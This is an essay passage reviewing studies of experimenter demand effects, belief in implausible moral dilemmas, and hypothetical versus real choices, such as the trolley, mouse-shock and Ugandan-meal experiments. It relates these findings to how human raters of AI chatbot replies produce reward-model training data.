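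Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, another site for paid participants, for three preregistered experiments: a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma in a vignette, and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Giving participants information about the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was for, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their answers in any of the three experiments. Responding to the moral dilemma is more like rating invented cases than most tasks in this literature are.

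### Pushing in both directions

A study can fail to detect a demand effect without showing how large an undetected one might be. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) presents a method for estimating those limits. The researchers tell one group that they expect a high answer and another group that they expect a low one. If these explicit cues are stronger than whatever people infer from the task itself, the average answer people would give without trying to please the researchers lies between the two group means.

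In one dictator game, a person receives $1 and decides how much to give to another participant. Some people read that they would do the researchers a favour by giving more than they normally would, and they gave 43 cents on average. Others read the same about giving less, and gave 25 cents on average. These two averages are the bounds. People who saw neither message gave 28 cents on average.

The width of the bounds depends heavily on the wording. Across 11 tasks, most of them games or choices involving small sums, asking for a favour moved the two groups about 0.6 standard deviations apart on average. When the researchers said only that they expected participants to do more, or less, than usual, the average gap was 0.13, and in most tasks it was not significantly different from zero. De Quidt and colleagues consider the milder wording strong enough for most studies because it is more explicit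 than the hints in a typical design.

The method fails if too many people defy the request, since the group asked for a high answer might then give a lower one. To test this, de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task once without a message and again with the favour wording. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change their answers, and 5% moved the other way.

The same method can bound a difference between two conditions, including a judgment shift. In an invented example, developers show raters the shed question in a realistic and a staged version. Raters asked to be lenient prefer the refusal 56% of the time in the realistic version and 70% in the staged one. Raters asked to be strict prefer it 64% and 79% of the time. The smallest shift consistent with these numbers is 70 − 64 = 6 percentage points, and the largest is 79 − 56 = 23. Because even the smallest is above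 zero, some of the shift would have to come from something other than a wish to please, such as disbelief in the story or the lack of real consequences.

De Quidt and colleagues also tested what makes people more responsive:

| Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|
| Real or hypothetical payoffs | No significant difference |
| Women or men | Women responded more to the favour wording, by about 0.15 standard deviations; no significant difference with the milder wording |
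| Attentive or inattentive people | Attentive people responded significantly more in a nationally representative panel, where about 65% failed the attention check; the difference on Mechanical Turk was not significant |
| Mechanical Turk or the representative panel | Almost no difference |

Paying people for their score weakened the effect of the favour wording in a task that consisted of pressing two keys for ten minutes. The wording separated the groups by 0.78 standard deviations when people earned nothing for their score, but by only 0.23 when they earned a cent per hundred points. Evidently, paying people to pursue a different goal can make them act less on the wish to please.

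### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. If Woodley and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had about 375 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 0.07 standard deviations. They would then have missed an effect of 0.13 standard deviations more than half the time, but detected one of 0.21 about four times in five. The dictator game results are harder to reconcile. In the earlier research, Mechanical Turk workers who read that the researchers expected generosity gave 0.26 standard deviations more than workers who read no such statement, whereas Woodley and colleagues detected no change in their version.

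Inattention partly explains the survey results. Without being told the hypothesis, a third of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents picked it from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating it explicitly raised this share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If a cue changes the beliefs of one person in five, and their answers shift by half a standard deviation, the group average shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations.

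The respondents also had a harder task than players of the dictator game, for whom "give more" was a direct instruction. A respondent who learns that free-speech arguments increase support for a rally has to work out which version of the article she has read and which answer would help. If a wish to please raises support equally among readers of both versions, the increase cancels out when researchers subtract one group's support from the other's. Mummolo and Peterson designed their method to leave out such a change because political scientists usually want to know the difference between the versions.

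A developer who trains a reward model has no such protection, because a cue that makes every rater favour refusals more also changes the reward gap.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use cues about the desired answer to erase a known finding, that people usually overpay for a small chance of winning and underpay for a large one. Across all groups, the 236 students in their laboratory sample offered $1.87 for a lottery ticket with an average payout of $1, and $6.33 for one with an average payout of $9. The researchers asked some students, as a favour, to make low offers and others to make high ones. Students asked to go low still overpaid for the $1 ticket by 74 cents, and those asked to go high still underpaid for the $9 ticket by $2.89.

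The cues did not erase or reverse any of the expected differences among the students or in the samples from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In the larger online samples, they did create a false difference where the true difference was close to zero. Cues could likewise create a false preference among raters when two replies are almost equally good.

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review this research and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. They are writing about experiments, whose designers typically try to hide what they want.

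### When pleasing the requester is the job

Developers tell raters what they want, so a rater who marks down a reply because the guidelines prohibit it is doing the job correctly, even if she would have judged it differently herself. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth make a similar allowance for experiments in which the researcher stands in for an employer, since the wish to please may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. Problems arise when a rater infers a wish that the developer doesn't have. For example, guidelines might say to answer everyday questions helpfully, but a rater who thinks the shed question is a trap might decide that the developer wants a refusal this time.

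The 25-cent bonus is probably the most relevant part of Mummolo and Peterson's study, although they included it as an unusual case. Mechanical Turk workers already need good approval ratings to qualify for many tasks. If a developer also checks raters against reference answers and drops those who disagree too often, raters have a continuing financial reason to guess the expected answer. Corneille and Lush set ordinary pay aside because it encourages people to do a decent job whatever the hypothesis is, but pay that depends on giving the expected answer also encourages them to guess what it is.

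Raters also get more clues about a study's purpose than survey respondents do. A respondent typically sees only one version of an article, while a rater comparing two replies sees the refusal and the explanation side by side, and the contrast may show her what the developer is testing. She may also judge hundreds of similar pairs. She can't ignore the instructions as easily as someone hurrying through a survey can, especially if she has to justify each grade in writing, as the television writer did.

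Orne's experiments are less relevant than their fame suggests. His students met the experimenter in person and hoped to contribute to science. Katya, the former journalist who wrote questions for a chatbot, didn't know whose chatbot it was, so she had no particular researcher to please. Orne's observations are useful mainly as a warning that people will find a purpose in almost any task.

Few studies have examined demand characteristics in settings more like ordinary work. In *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012), McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton found only seven studies designed to measure how demand characteristics affect behaviour outside the laboratory. Five were about health, and the designs were generally poor.

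The experiments suggest that knowing a requester's hypothesis changes people's answers only slightly, if at all, when they have no strong reason to act on it. An explicit request or a payment can change answers more. Raters often have both, but they may disagree about what an unusual case is meant to test. If half of them think the shed question is about burglary and half think it is about excessive caution, their attempts to please may largely cancel out. But nearly all of them will make the same guess under a heading such as "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things".

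## Do people judge an implausible story differently from a believable one?

A rater who isn't trying to please anyone may still give a misleading answer if she doesn't believe the story and judges a different one instead. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the reader is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five. The reader must assume that the push would work and that nothing else would.

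Suppose a rater accepts that the five will die if she does nothing and that the stranger will die if she pushes him, but thinks his body has only a probability p of stopping the trolley. Pushing him then saves a net 5p − 1 lives on average. That is 4 if she fully believes the story (p = 1), 0.5 if p = 0.3, and zero if p = 0.2. A consequentialist who puts p at 0.1 should refuse to push, and her answer would look the same as that of a deontologist who fully believes the story.

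She may also suspect that the author has left out a better option. If she thinks a shout has a 40% chance of getting all five workers off the track, shouting saves two lives on average. Pushing kills one person and has a probability p of saving five, for a net average of 5p − 1 lives saved, so it beats shouting only if p is above 0.6. She can therefore think the push would probably work and still reject it in favour of shouting, which the question doesn't offer.

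Chatbot users can tell equally unlikely stories. Suppose the user who wants to open a shed lock now says that his small son is trapped inside with a leaking gas cylinder and the fire brigade is an hour away. As before, one reply explains how to open the lock and the other refuses. Say a rater thinks that explaining would do 4 units of good if the story is true and 1 unit of harm if a burglar made it up. If she gives the story a probability p of being true, the expected value of explaining is 4p − (1 − p), which is again 5p − 1, so she will prefer the refusal if p is below one in five. She may also mark down the explanation for not suggesting that the father break the door.

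Her doubt may be reasonable, since people do lie to chatbots and the model can't check the story either. But if the developer's instructions stipulate that the boy is in the shed, the developer wants to know what the model should do in that situation, and a rater who still doubts it is answering a different question. Nothing in the data records her doubt, so the reward model learns from a text in which a child is suffocating, paired with a preference for refusing.

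### What people believe when told that an outcome is certain

In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) gave 401 online participants one of two stories and asked them for these private probabilities. In the car dilemma, a truck driver can swerve into a passer-by or hit a stopped car and send the five people inside over a cliff. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. Shou and Song stated both who would die and who would survive, whereas in an earlier experiment they had stated only who would die.

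Participants still didn't treat the outcomes as certain. Shou and Song's regression results imply that, on average, people gave the five a 74% chance of surviving if the driver swerved, but a 40% chance if the participant pushed James. Among those who had to choose between the two original options, about 73% thought it morally better to swerve and 41% to push.

People also thought the five might survive if nobody intervened, and that the lone victim might die anyway. In the hostage dilemma, the five had a 32% chance of surviving if the participant refused. James had an 86% chance of dying if pushed and a 60% chance of dying if not. On those averages, pushing him saves

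5 × (0.40 − 0.32) − (0.86 − 0.60) = 0.14 lives.

The same calculation from participants' own estimates gives a net gain of about two lives for the car dilemma, compared with almost none for the other story. Both stories were supposed to offer a net gain of four.

Shou and Song tested whether people who had already refused to kill lowered their probability estimates to justify themselves. They had some participants give their estimates before choosing, and offered others a third option in which nobody would die, which left them with nothing to justify. The estimates hardly changed. About nine in ten of those offered the third option took it, so a reader who only imagines such an option may find it hard to ignore.

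Shou and Song conclude that these beliefs can't fully explain people's choices, because almost everyone who refused to kill still expected a better outcome from killing. That conclusion is doubtful because their formula for expected survivors, as printed, subtracts some survivors it should add, including the five hostages who might live if the participant refuses. This makes refusing look much worse than participants' estimates imply. With the signs corrected, killing and refusing have nearly the same average number of expected survivors in the hostage dilemma.

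Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, also found this in seven studies with 968 participants. Even when told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, people substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford varied how likely an act was to work. In their first experiment, 225 people rated four versions of each of five stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In one story, a hospital attendant can divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. Participants learned that a lethal amount had a 50% chance of reaching the five within ten minutes, and then that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed. Across the stories,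 people found the act less permissible when it was less likely to work.

The trolley story was an exception. Its clue was the length of an old, frayed wire that carried the signal to the switch, and changing the length didn't affect ratings. Brand and Oaksford suspect that participants didn't believe a longer wire would matter. In a second experiment, with 70 people, they stated the chances of success outright, and ratings of the trolley story then changed too. They argue that participants in the first experiment weren't just trying to please the researchers, since they would then have responded to the wire as well. However, each person saw all four versions of every story, which made the purpose easy to guess.

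Probability also made little difference when people judged whether a doctor could kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Most people already considered this close to forbidden, so their ratings couldn't fall much further. Raters might likewise reject a request for nerve agent instructions however believable the excuse, but the story could matter more for the shed request.

In *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019) conclude from six studies that people are "non-consequentialists who are sensitive to expected value". People may object to killing in itself and still object less when it is likely to save more lives, so the results above don't mean that people only count expected survivors.

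### Changing only how plausible the story is

Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019) tested this most directly in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*. They wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each moral dilemma but kept the actions and their stated consequences the same. In two experiments with 417 people in total, the implausible versions led to more deontological judgments.

The versions of the dilemma differed in whether the action seemed likely to work as promised and whether a better alternative seemed to be missing. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, report that the two factors influenced judgments independently and that their effects added up, so a doubtful promise and a missing alternative would affect judgments more together than either would alone.

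Körner, Joffe and Deutsch consider two explanations. One is the cost–benefit calculation in the footbridge example, and the other is reactance, or resistance to being pressured into something. A reader who notices that the author has blocked every way out may refuse to go along with the choice. Both explanations predict more deontological judgments, so the increase alone can't distinguish them. The separate effects of the two kinds of plausibility fit a cost–benefit calculation well, since a lower p and a better alternative each make pushing less attractive. But reactance could also produce separate effects, because a reader might resent an absurd promise and a missing alternative for different reasons.

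If cost–benefit reasoning is responsible, disbelief makes raters stricter in these dilemmas because the doubtful facts are reasons for breaking a rule, and it could make them more lenient elsewhere. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and adds that he will use the loaf to bring down an airliner. A rater who believed him would want the model to refuse, while one who found the threat ridiculous would probably approve the recipe. A developer therefore needs to know which reply the unbelievable fact supports before predicting the direction of the shift.

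People who doubt a story may also just prefer to do nothing. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022) points out that the deontological option in trolley dilemmas always involves inaction, so researchers can't tell whether people who choose it respect the rule or are reluctant to act. For a chatbot, the closest thing to inaction is a refusal. A rater who isn't sure what to make of the boy in the shed might choose a refusal as the safer reply without estimating any probability.

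A general mood of distrust may have a less predictable effect than disbelief in a particular claim. Conway, Weiss and colleagues (2018) propose in *Distrusting your moral compass* that distrust strengthens both of the opposing inclinations in a dilemma. If both grew equally, a suspicious rater would feel more torn, but the share of raters choosing each reply might not change.

In their second experiment, Carron and colleagues asked 320 French students to imagine being in charge of a hospital that had run out of oxygen or, for about half of them, antibiotics. They could take the supply from one patient in critical condition, which would kill him, to save five others. In the plausible versions, this was certain to work, and the text explained why other solutions, such as moving patients to another hospital, wouldn't. In the implausible versions, success was uncertain and readers could imagine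 better options.

On a scale from 1 to 6, support for taking the patient's supply averaged 3.91 for the plausible versions and 3.53 for the implausible ones. The difference is about 0.31 standard deviations, somewhat more than the average of 0.21 in the meta-analysis of cues about a study's purpose. Unlike Körner, Joffe and Deutsch, Carron and colleagues changed what they told people about the chances of success, so some of the difference may come from people accepting what they read rather than disbelieving it.

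Almost all of the difference came from the question of whether people would take the oxygen or antibiotics. Plausibility had no detectable effect on how appropriate they thought taking them was, though Körner, Joffe and Deutsch did find an effect on appropriateness. The disagreement matters for AI feedback because raters usually judge whether a model's reply is appropriate, not what they would do themselves. InstructGPT's contractors were told to imagine which answer they would want from an assistant, which is somewhere between those two kinds of judgment.

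Even the detailed assurances only partly convinced participants. Carron and colleagues asked them how plausible it was that no better option existed. The average rating was 2.20 out of 6 for the implausible versions and 3.12 for the versions that explicitly ruled out other options. Adding another sentence to a prompt to rule out alternatives may therefore make raters somewhat less doubtful without persuading most of them.

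### Cases that people find funny

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Revisiting External Validity* that people may not take far-fetched dilemmas seriously. In their survey of undergraduates, 63% said they laughed at least a little at the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can stop a trolley by pushing a man in front of it, and 33% laughed at the version in which a bystander diverts the trolley with a switch. The students found the footbridge version funnier even though they thought pushing the man was worse than flipping the switch.

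Bauman and colleagues worry that amused people are partly disengaged from the moral question and may pay less attention to the deaths to stay in a good mood. The survey shows that people laugh, but not that laughing changes their verdicts. Another of their demonstrations comes closer to showing a difference in judgment. People who hold a strong moral conviction usually feel uncomfortable around those who disagree with it. Bauman and colleagues found no significant link between conviction and discomfort among most participants, who considered the trolley problems fairly unrealistic, but they did find one among the minority who considered the problems more realistic. So two people could give the same answer to a dilemma even if only one of them regarded it as a serious moral matter.

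Asking people whether they took a case seriously isn't enough to rule out the effects of disbelief. Bauman and colleagues describe experiments by Joshua Greene's group in which participants could say that the description was too unrealistic to take seriously. About 5% did so in one study and 12% in another, and the researchers excluded them. In two studies, doubts about whether the action would work still significantly affected the remaining participants' choices. Some people may not realize that disbelief influenced them, and others may be reluctant to tell a researcher that the study is absurd.

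Bauman and colleagues recommend keeping the trade-offs but putting them in situations where people really face them, such as product safety, layoffs or scarce medical supplies. Körner and Deutsch later used dilemmas from history. In one, the head of the French biomedicine agency must decide in 2007 whether to allow a new criterion of death for organ donors. The criterion would save many transplant patients, but a few donors whom doctors might have revived would die. Across two studies with 789 participants, people found these dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual ones. Körner and Deutsch caution that dilemmas have no correct answer, so people's judgments of plausible versions aren't necessarily less biased. Which judgments a developer should prefer is partly a philosophical question.

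### Making a story look real

A realistic setting doesn't necessarily make the important facts more believable. In their first experiment, in January 2021, Carron and colleagues gave each of 140 people one of two hospital dilemmas. One involved a new coronavirus and a shortage of oxygen, and the other involved contaminated water and a shortage of antibiotics. People rated the coronavirus story as more likely to happen in real life (an average of 5.30 out of 6, compared with 4.40), but the two groups' moral answers didn't differ significantly.

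Participants had similar doubts in both stories about whether the action would save the five. The average rating on this question was 3.76 out of 6, with no significant difference between versions. The pandemic had made the situation more familiar without making the promised outcome more believable. An experiment of this size would fail to detect an effect of 0.31 standard deviations about half the time, but the larger second experiment also found no effect of the pandemic setting. Neither setting was as far-fetched as a man stopping a trolley with his body, so the result is weak evidence about absurd situations.

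Political scientists have tested other kinds of realism because they often use invented crises and candidates in surveys. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated three well-known survey experiments and varied how abstract the vignettes were:

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether they described the situation as hypothetical or real | No evidence of a substantive change in any of the three experiments |
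| Whether the people or countries were real or invented | Little change overall, but in an experiment on endorsements, well-known real endorsers had stronger effects than obscure or invented ones |
| How much background they included | More background weakened the effects of the information under study |

The first result concerns only how the scenario was described. Respondents were answering a survey in both versions, and their answers had no real consequences for them. The result therefore doesn't show that people choose the same way when something is at stake. To test that, researchers have to compare survey answers with actual choices.

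The third result is a reason not to add detail just to make a case feel real. Brutger and colleagues found that people who read more background were less able to recall the information that the experiment was about. If a prompt writer gave the father in the shed example a job, a street and a quarrel with his neighbour, those details might distract raters from the gas leak. Raters who overlooked the emergency might then prefer the refusal, even if they would have found the emergency believable. Brutger and colleagues suggest using short vignettes to test whether a piece of information has any effect, and richer ones to measure how much it matters among everything else people notice.

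Changing the format also seems to make little difference. Sarah Kreps and Stephen Roblin found that presenting text about a conflict as a mock news story rather than plain text didn't affect support for the conflict, according to *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024). Harris and Lin-Greenberg tested realistic graphics in three experiments. In the first, respondents read about attacks by Iranian-backed militias and then saw President Biden's response, either as a realistic picture of a tweet or as the same words in plain text. The picture didn't affect how credible they found his threat, whether they thought Iranian officials would believe it, or how realistic they found the crisis. It also didn't help them remember the details. People who saw the picture were more supportive of the president, but the difference wasn't significant when the researchers repeated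 the experiment with 1,206 new respondents.

The third experiment used an earlier study of whether Americans would support a nuclear strike on an Al Qaeda laboratory. The researchers varied how effective nuclear weapons were compared with conventional ones, and showed the information either as a newspaper article or as plain text. Across the three experiments, the format generally made little difference.

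These findings are compatible with those of Körner, Joffe and Deutsch because the studies changed different things. Harris and Lin-Greenberg gave both groups the same information and changed only its appearance, while Körner and colleagues changed how believable the crucial facts were. Presenting a trolley story in a newspaper layout, for example, would not make it more plausible that a man's body could stop the trolley.

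Harris and Lin-Greenberg's second experiment shows that a realistic format can make people more suspicious. Respondents learned about a supposedly leaked intelligence report on Russia's involvement in chemical attacks in Syria. In two samples, those who saw a picture of the report, with an official seal and serial number, were more likely to doubt that it was authentic than those who read plain text. The document may have looked fake because the researchers had left out the usual secrecy markings, which federal regulations restrict. Respondents may also have doubted that an internet survey would show them a real leak.

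Yet the picture didn't significantly change their belief that Russia had supplied the weapons, so people could doubt the document without doubting its claim. Similarly, adding spelling mistakes and a timestamp to the father's message might affect whether raters think a real user wrote it, but do little to convince them that his son is in the shed. A jammed lock and a lost key would be easier to believe than a leaking gas cylinder, even if the message looked no more authentic.

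## Do judgments of hypothetical cases match choices with real consequences?

Calling a scenario real or hypothetical made little difference to people's answers in the surveys that Brutger and colleagues repeated, but the answers had no real consequences in either version. Other researchers have compared what people say about a hypothetical case with what they do when someone will get hurt, lose money or miss out on a job.

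Stated and real choices can agree in one respect and differ in another. Suppose three reviewers at a shop say they would approve nine, seven and five out of ten refund requests, but they approve six, four and two when real money is involved. The stated *level* is three refunds too high on average, but the *ranking* of the reviewers from most to least generous is correct. If they had approved five, seven and nine instead, the average would be right and the ranking reversed. They might also be wrong about the *weight* they give each factor, for example by saying that a receipt matters most but deciding mainly by how polite the customer is.

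Training a reward model requires both the level and the weights to be right, because the level sets the reward gap between two replies and the model learns from the weights which features of a reply earn approval. Ranking matters mainly to developers who select raters by their answers or fit a model to one person's preferences.

### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a trolley problem that people could act on. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that a very painful but nonlethal shock would reach the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In the laboratory, 192 students made this decision, while another 83 read a description of the same scene and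 said whether they would press the button. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students in the laboratory did not know that.

Of the students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would leave the button alone. In the laboratory, 16% left it alone. With groups of this size, the true gap could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points. On the scale that a reward model uses, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share choosing to press, the value was 0.66 for the students who only read about the mice and 1.66 in the laboratory. The difference of 1.0 is larger than the 0.69 in the invented example about the shed lock.

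The written version was hypothetical but not far-fetched, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the lack of consequences. But the laboratory version also differed in having live animals, a countdown and an experimenter standing in the background. A student who has just seen a button and a clock may feel that they are supposed to press the button, even though the briefing said that the experiment was not about obedience.

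All the students had also rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim to save several in ten standard dilemmas. Among those who only read about the mice, students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link). Among those who faced the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which Bostyn and colleagues could not distinguish from 1. Their Bayes factor of 5.61 in favour of no link means that the data were 5.61 times as likely if there was no link as they were under the range of possible links the researchers had allowed for.

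The ratings were still related to what happened in the laboratory. Among students who pressed the button, those who had approved of sacrifice on paper did so sooner. Students who had approved also reported less doubt and discomfort. But none of the personality measures predicted the real decision, although two of them, enjoyment of hard thinking and antisocial tendencies, were associated with greater approval of sacrifice on paper.

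Timing may explain some of this. The hypothetical question about mice came straight after the ten dilemmas, whereas the laboratory visit came one or two weeks later. People who answer similar questions in one sitting may try to be consistent, which would strengthen the link between their answers to the dilemmas and their answer to the hypothetical question.

### Reading the same data again

The claim that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior" drew several commentaries. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't prove that the two links differ. They tested the difference and found that it was not significant. In the published figures, the two odds ratios differ by 0.46 on the logarithmic scale, which is less than the standard error of about 0.50.

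In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and say they missed an opportunity by not planning the study for such a test. With 275 students, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They still think it more likely than not that hypothetical judgments relate more strongly to hypothetical choices than to real ones, because they found a Bayes factor of 5.11 for a positive difference and 3.47 for no difference. This comparison is doubtful, because 5.11 seems to be the odds that the difference is positive rather than negative, which leaves out the possibility that it is zero.

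Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, questioned the finding of no link between hypothetical judgments and real decisions. The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal to sacrifice separately, and Bostyn and colleagues had entered the two ratings separately in their analysis. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, since the students in the laboratory had to choose between the two actions. The odds ratio for real decisions was then 1.56, which was close to significant (p = 0.077). The Bayes factor for no link fell from 5.61 to 0.95, which means the data fitted a link about as well as no link.

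Bostyn and Roets object that a difference score treats a student who approves of both options the same as one who disapproves of both. They also note that approval of refusing, taken alone, did not significantly predict even the hypothetical choice. Both points are fair, but a conclusion is weak if it depends on how the researchers combine two ratings. The experiment is better evidence that the level changed than that the ranking disappeared. It had a good chance of detecting a link of about r = 0.15, so a strong link in the laboratory is unlikely.

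More broadly, Plunkett and Greene object to researchers expecting trolley problems to show how individuals differ. People reliably approve of diverting the trolley with a switch and disapprove of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The dilemmas helped researchers explain this contrast long before anyone used them to sort individuals. A set of dilemmas could therefore be good for measuring how much a factor such as hands-on harm affects people's judgments, but poor for ranking people.

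Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, wonder whether the students believed the shocks were real, since Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with fake shocks are so famous. Bostyn and Roets reply that only 12 students said they had been completely certain that no shock would come, and that leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. But on average the students put the chance of a fake at 55%, so the "real" condition only partly tested choices that they believed had real consequences. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because the researchers asked after the countdown had ended without a shock.

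Doubt about whether the machine works should distort the choice less than doubt about the footbridge story does. If a student thinks the machine works with probability q, pressing the button spares a net 5q − q = 4q mice on average, which is positive for any q above zero. Doubt could make the decision feel less serious, but unlike doubt about the footbridge story, it gives a consequentialist no reason to change her answer.

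### When real choices go the other way

In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) found a gap in the opposite direction. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, would lose a meal. Some made the decision for real, and others predicted what they would do. The table shows the percentages Colman and colleagues give for both experiments, along with the change on the reward scale.

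| Who decided, and what was at stake | Said they would intervene | Intervened for real | Change on the reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, a shock to mice | 66% | 84% | +1.0 |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% | −0.9 |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% | −1.0 |

All three gaps are about the same size, but they differ in sign. The last row would worry a developer most, because a clear majority for intervening in the hypothetical case became a nearly even split when the choice was real. Suppose a model initially chooses each option half the time, and a developer trains it with the β of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The formula from the first section implies that the model would intervene almost every time if trained on the hypothetical answers, but 12% of the time if trained on the real choices. Yet the 49% who intervened in the real case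 is too close to half to count as a majority against intervening.

Bostyn and Roets suggest several reasons why the experiments disagree. In one experiment, the mice were in the room and faced immediate pain. In the other, the meals were a gift from the experiment, so the children gained food whatever anyone chose. The effect also came weeks later, on another continent. People may treat inflicting a harm differently from withdrawing a benefit. But neither experiment varied these features, so the explanations remain guesses.

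Colman and colleagues offer another explanation for the mouse result. Calm people often fail to predict how they will act when they are emotional, and may overestimate how bad they will feel. A student who imagines shocking a mouse may therefore expect to find it harder than it is. This doesn't explain the meals result, where people overestimated how readily they would intervene.

Bostyn and colleagues also suggested that people might use hypothetical answers to look virtuous. This could explain almost any result, because refusing to hurt an innocent mouse and rescuing five children from hunger both look virtuous.

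The evidence is a little clearer when people's own money is at stake. According to Colman and colleagues, participants in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Participants in the experiments with mice and meals did not have to give up anything of their own, so those experiments could not show whether people overstate what they would sacrifice.

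### Judging an act and performing it

Most of these comparisons concern what people would do themselves, whereas raters usually judge a model's reply. Colman and colleagues raise a similar objection to the mouse experiment, in which the researchers did not ask either group whether pressing the button was morally appropriate. The researchers instead compared the button press with students' ratings of how appropriate the acts in ten other stories were. Someone can think it right to press the button and still fail to do it, so a mismatch would not prove that their judgment changed when the mice became real.

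In a later experiment with the Ugandan meals, Gold, Pulford and Colman recorded both judgments and actions. In one version, participants could click a switch, as before. In another, modelled on the footbridge, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to intervene with the switch than with the photograph. But the rates at which participants clicked and dragged did not differ significantly, so any effect of the hands-on method on their actions was too small for the experiment to detect. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did.

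In the experiment closest to a rater's work, people judged decisions that others were really making. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, replaced the victims in the trolley problem with quiz participants who could lose their winnings. One group judged hypothetical scenarios, and another judged decisions made in the laboratory with real winnings. They report that moral judgments differed between the hypothetical and the real scenarios. So the lack of consequences can affect how people judge others' conduct, as well as their predictions about themselves.

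Gold and colleagues focused on how much the decision-maker's role in the story matters. In the hypothetical experiment, moving from a trolley to the more familiar setting reversed the effect of that role. The role's weight, when estimated from the outlandish case, therefore had the wrong sign for the ordinary one, even with no real money at stake.

Moral judgments can be useful even when they don't predict behaviour. Bostyn and Roets agree that people's views on hypothetical dilemmas are worth knowing, partly because people judge one another's character by their answers. A developer who wants to know which replies the public would consider decent may need these judgments more than a record of what the public does. A mismatch between judgments and actions doesn't show which is the better standard.

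### Shocks to people

Bostyn's group later ran similar studies with human victims and far more participants. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 people across two studies chose between letting two others receive a painful electric shock and having a third person receive one instead. This time the shocks were real, though safe, and the possible victims were working with the researchers.

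In the experiment Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one in which a general can bomb a terrorist hideout but will also hit a nearby kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. To redirect an electric shock, participants had to go over to the third person, make eye contact and press a button attached to that person's shoulder.

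Hypothetical answers "moderately predict real-life behavior", according to the paper. Bostyn's article for general readers calls the connection "only very modest". Both describe a correlation, in which people who approved of sacrifice in the written dilemmas were somewhat more likely to choose it in the real one. The average rates of approval and choice can't be compared, because the written dilemmas involved bombs and deaths while the real one involved brief pain. The result still weakens the earlier claim that answers to such dilemmas are unrelated to behaviour, and it comes from a sample four times the size of the group that decided about real mice.

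After the shocks, the researchers offered participants the same choice again, and about a third switched. Most who switched wanted to share the pain fairly. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not help predict the second. This is possible even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. If 79% of people chose one particular option in each round and the two decisions were unrelated, 33% would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

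If one real decision predicts the next so poorly, a questionnaire can't be expected to predict either of them well. The low correlation between hypothetical answers and real choices may partly reflect how changeable the real choices are, rather than any fault in the hypothetical answers. But the two real decisions differed in that, by the second, some of the people in the chairs had already suffered and others had not. Written dilemmas seldom mention this kind of history, and a rater who reads a single message from a user likewise doesn't know what happened to that user the day before.

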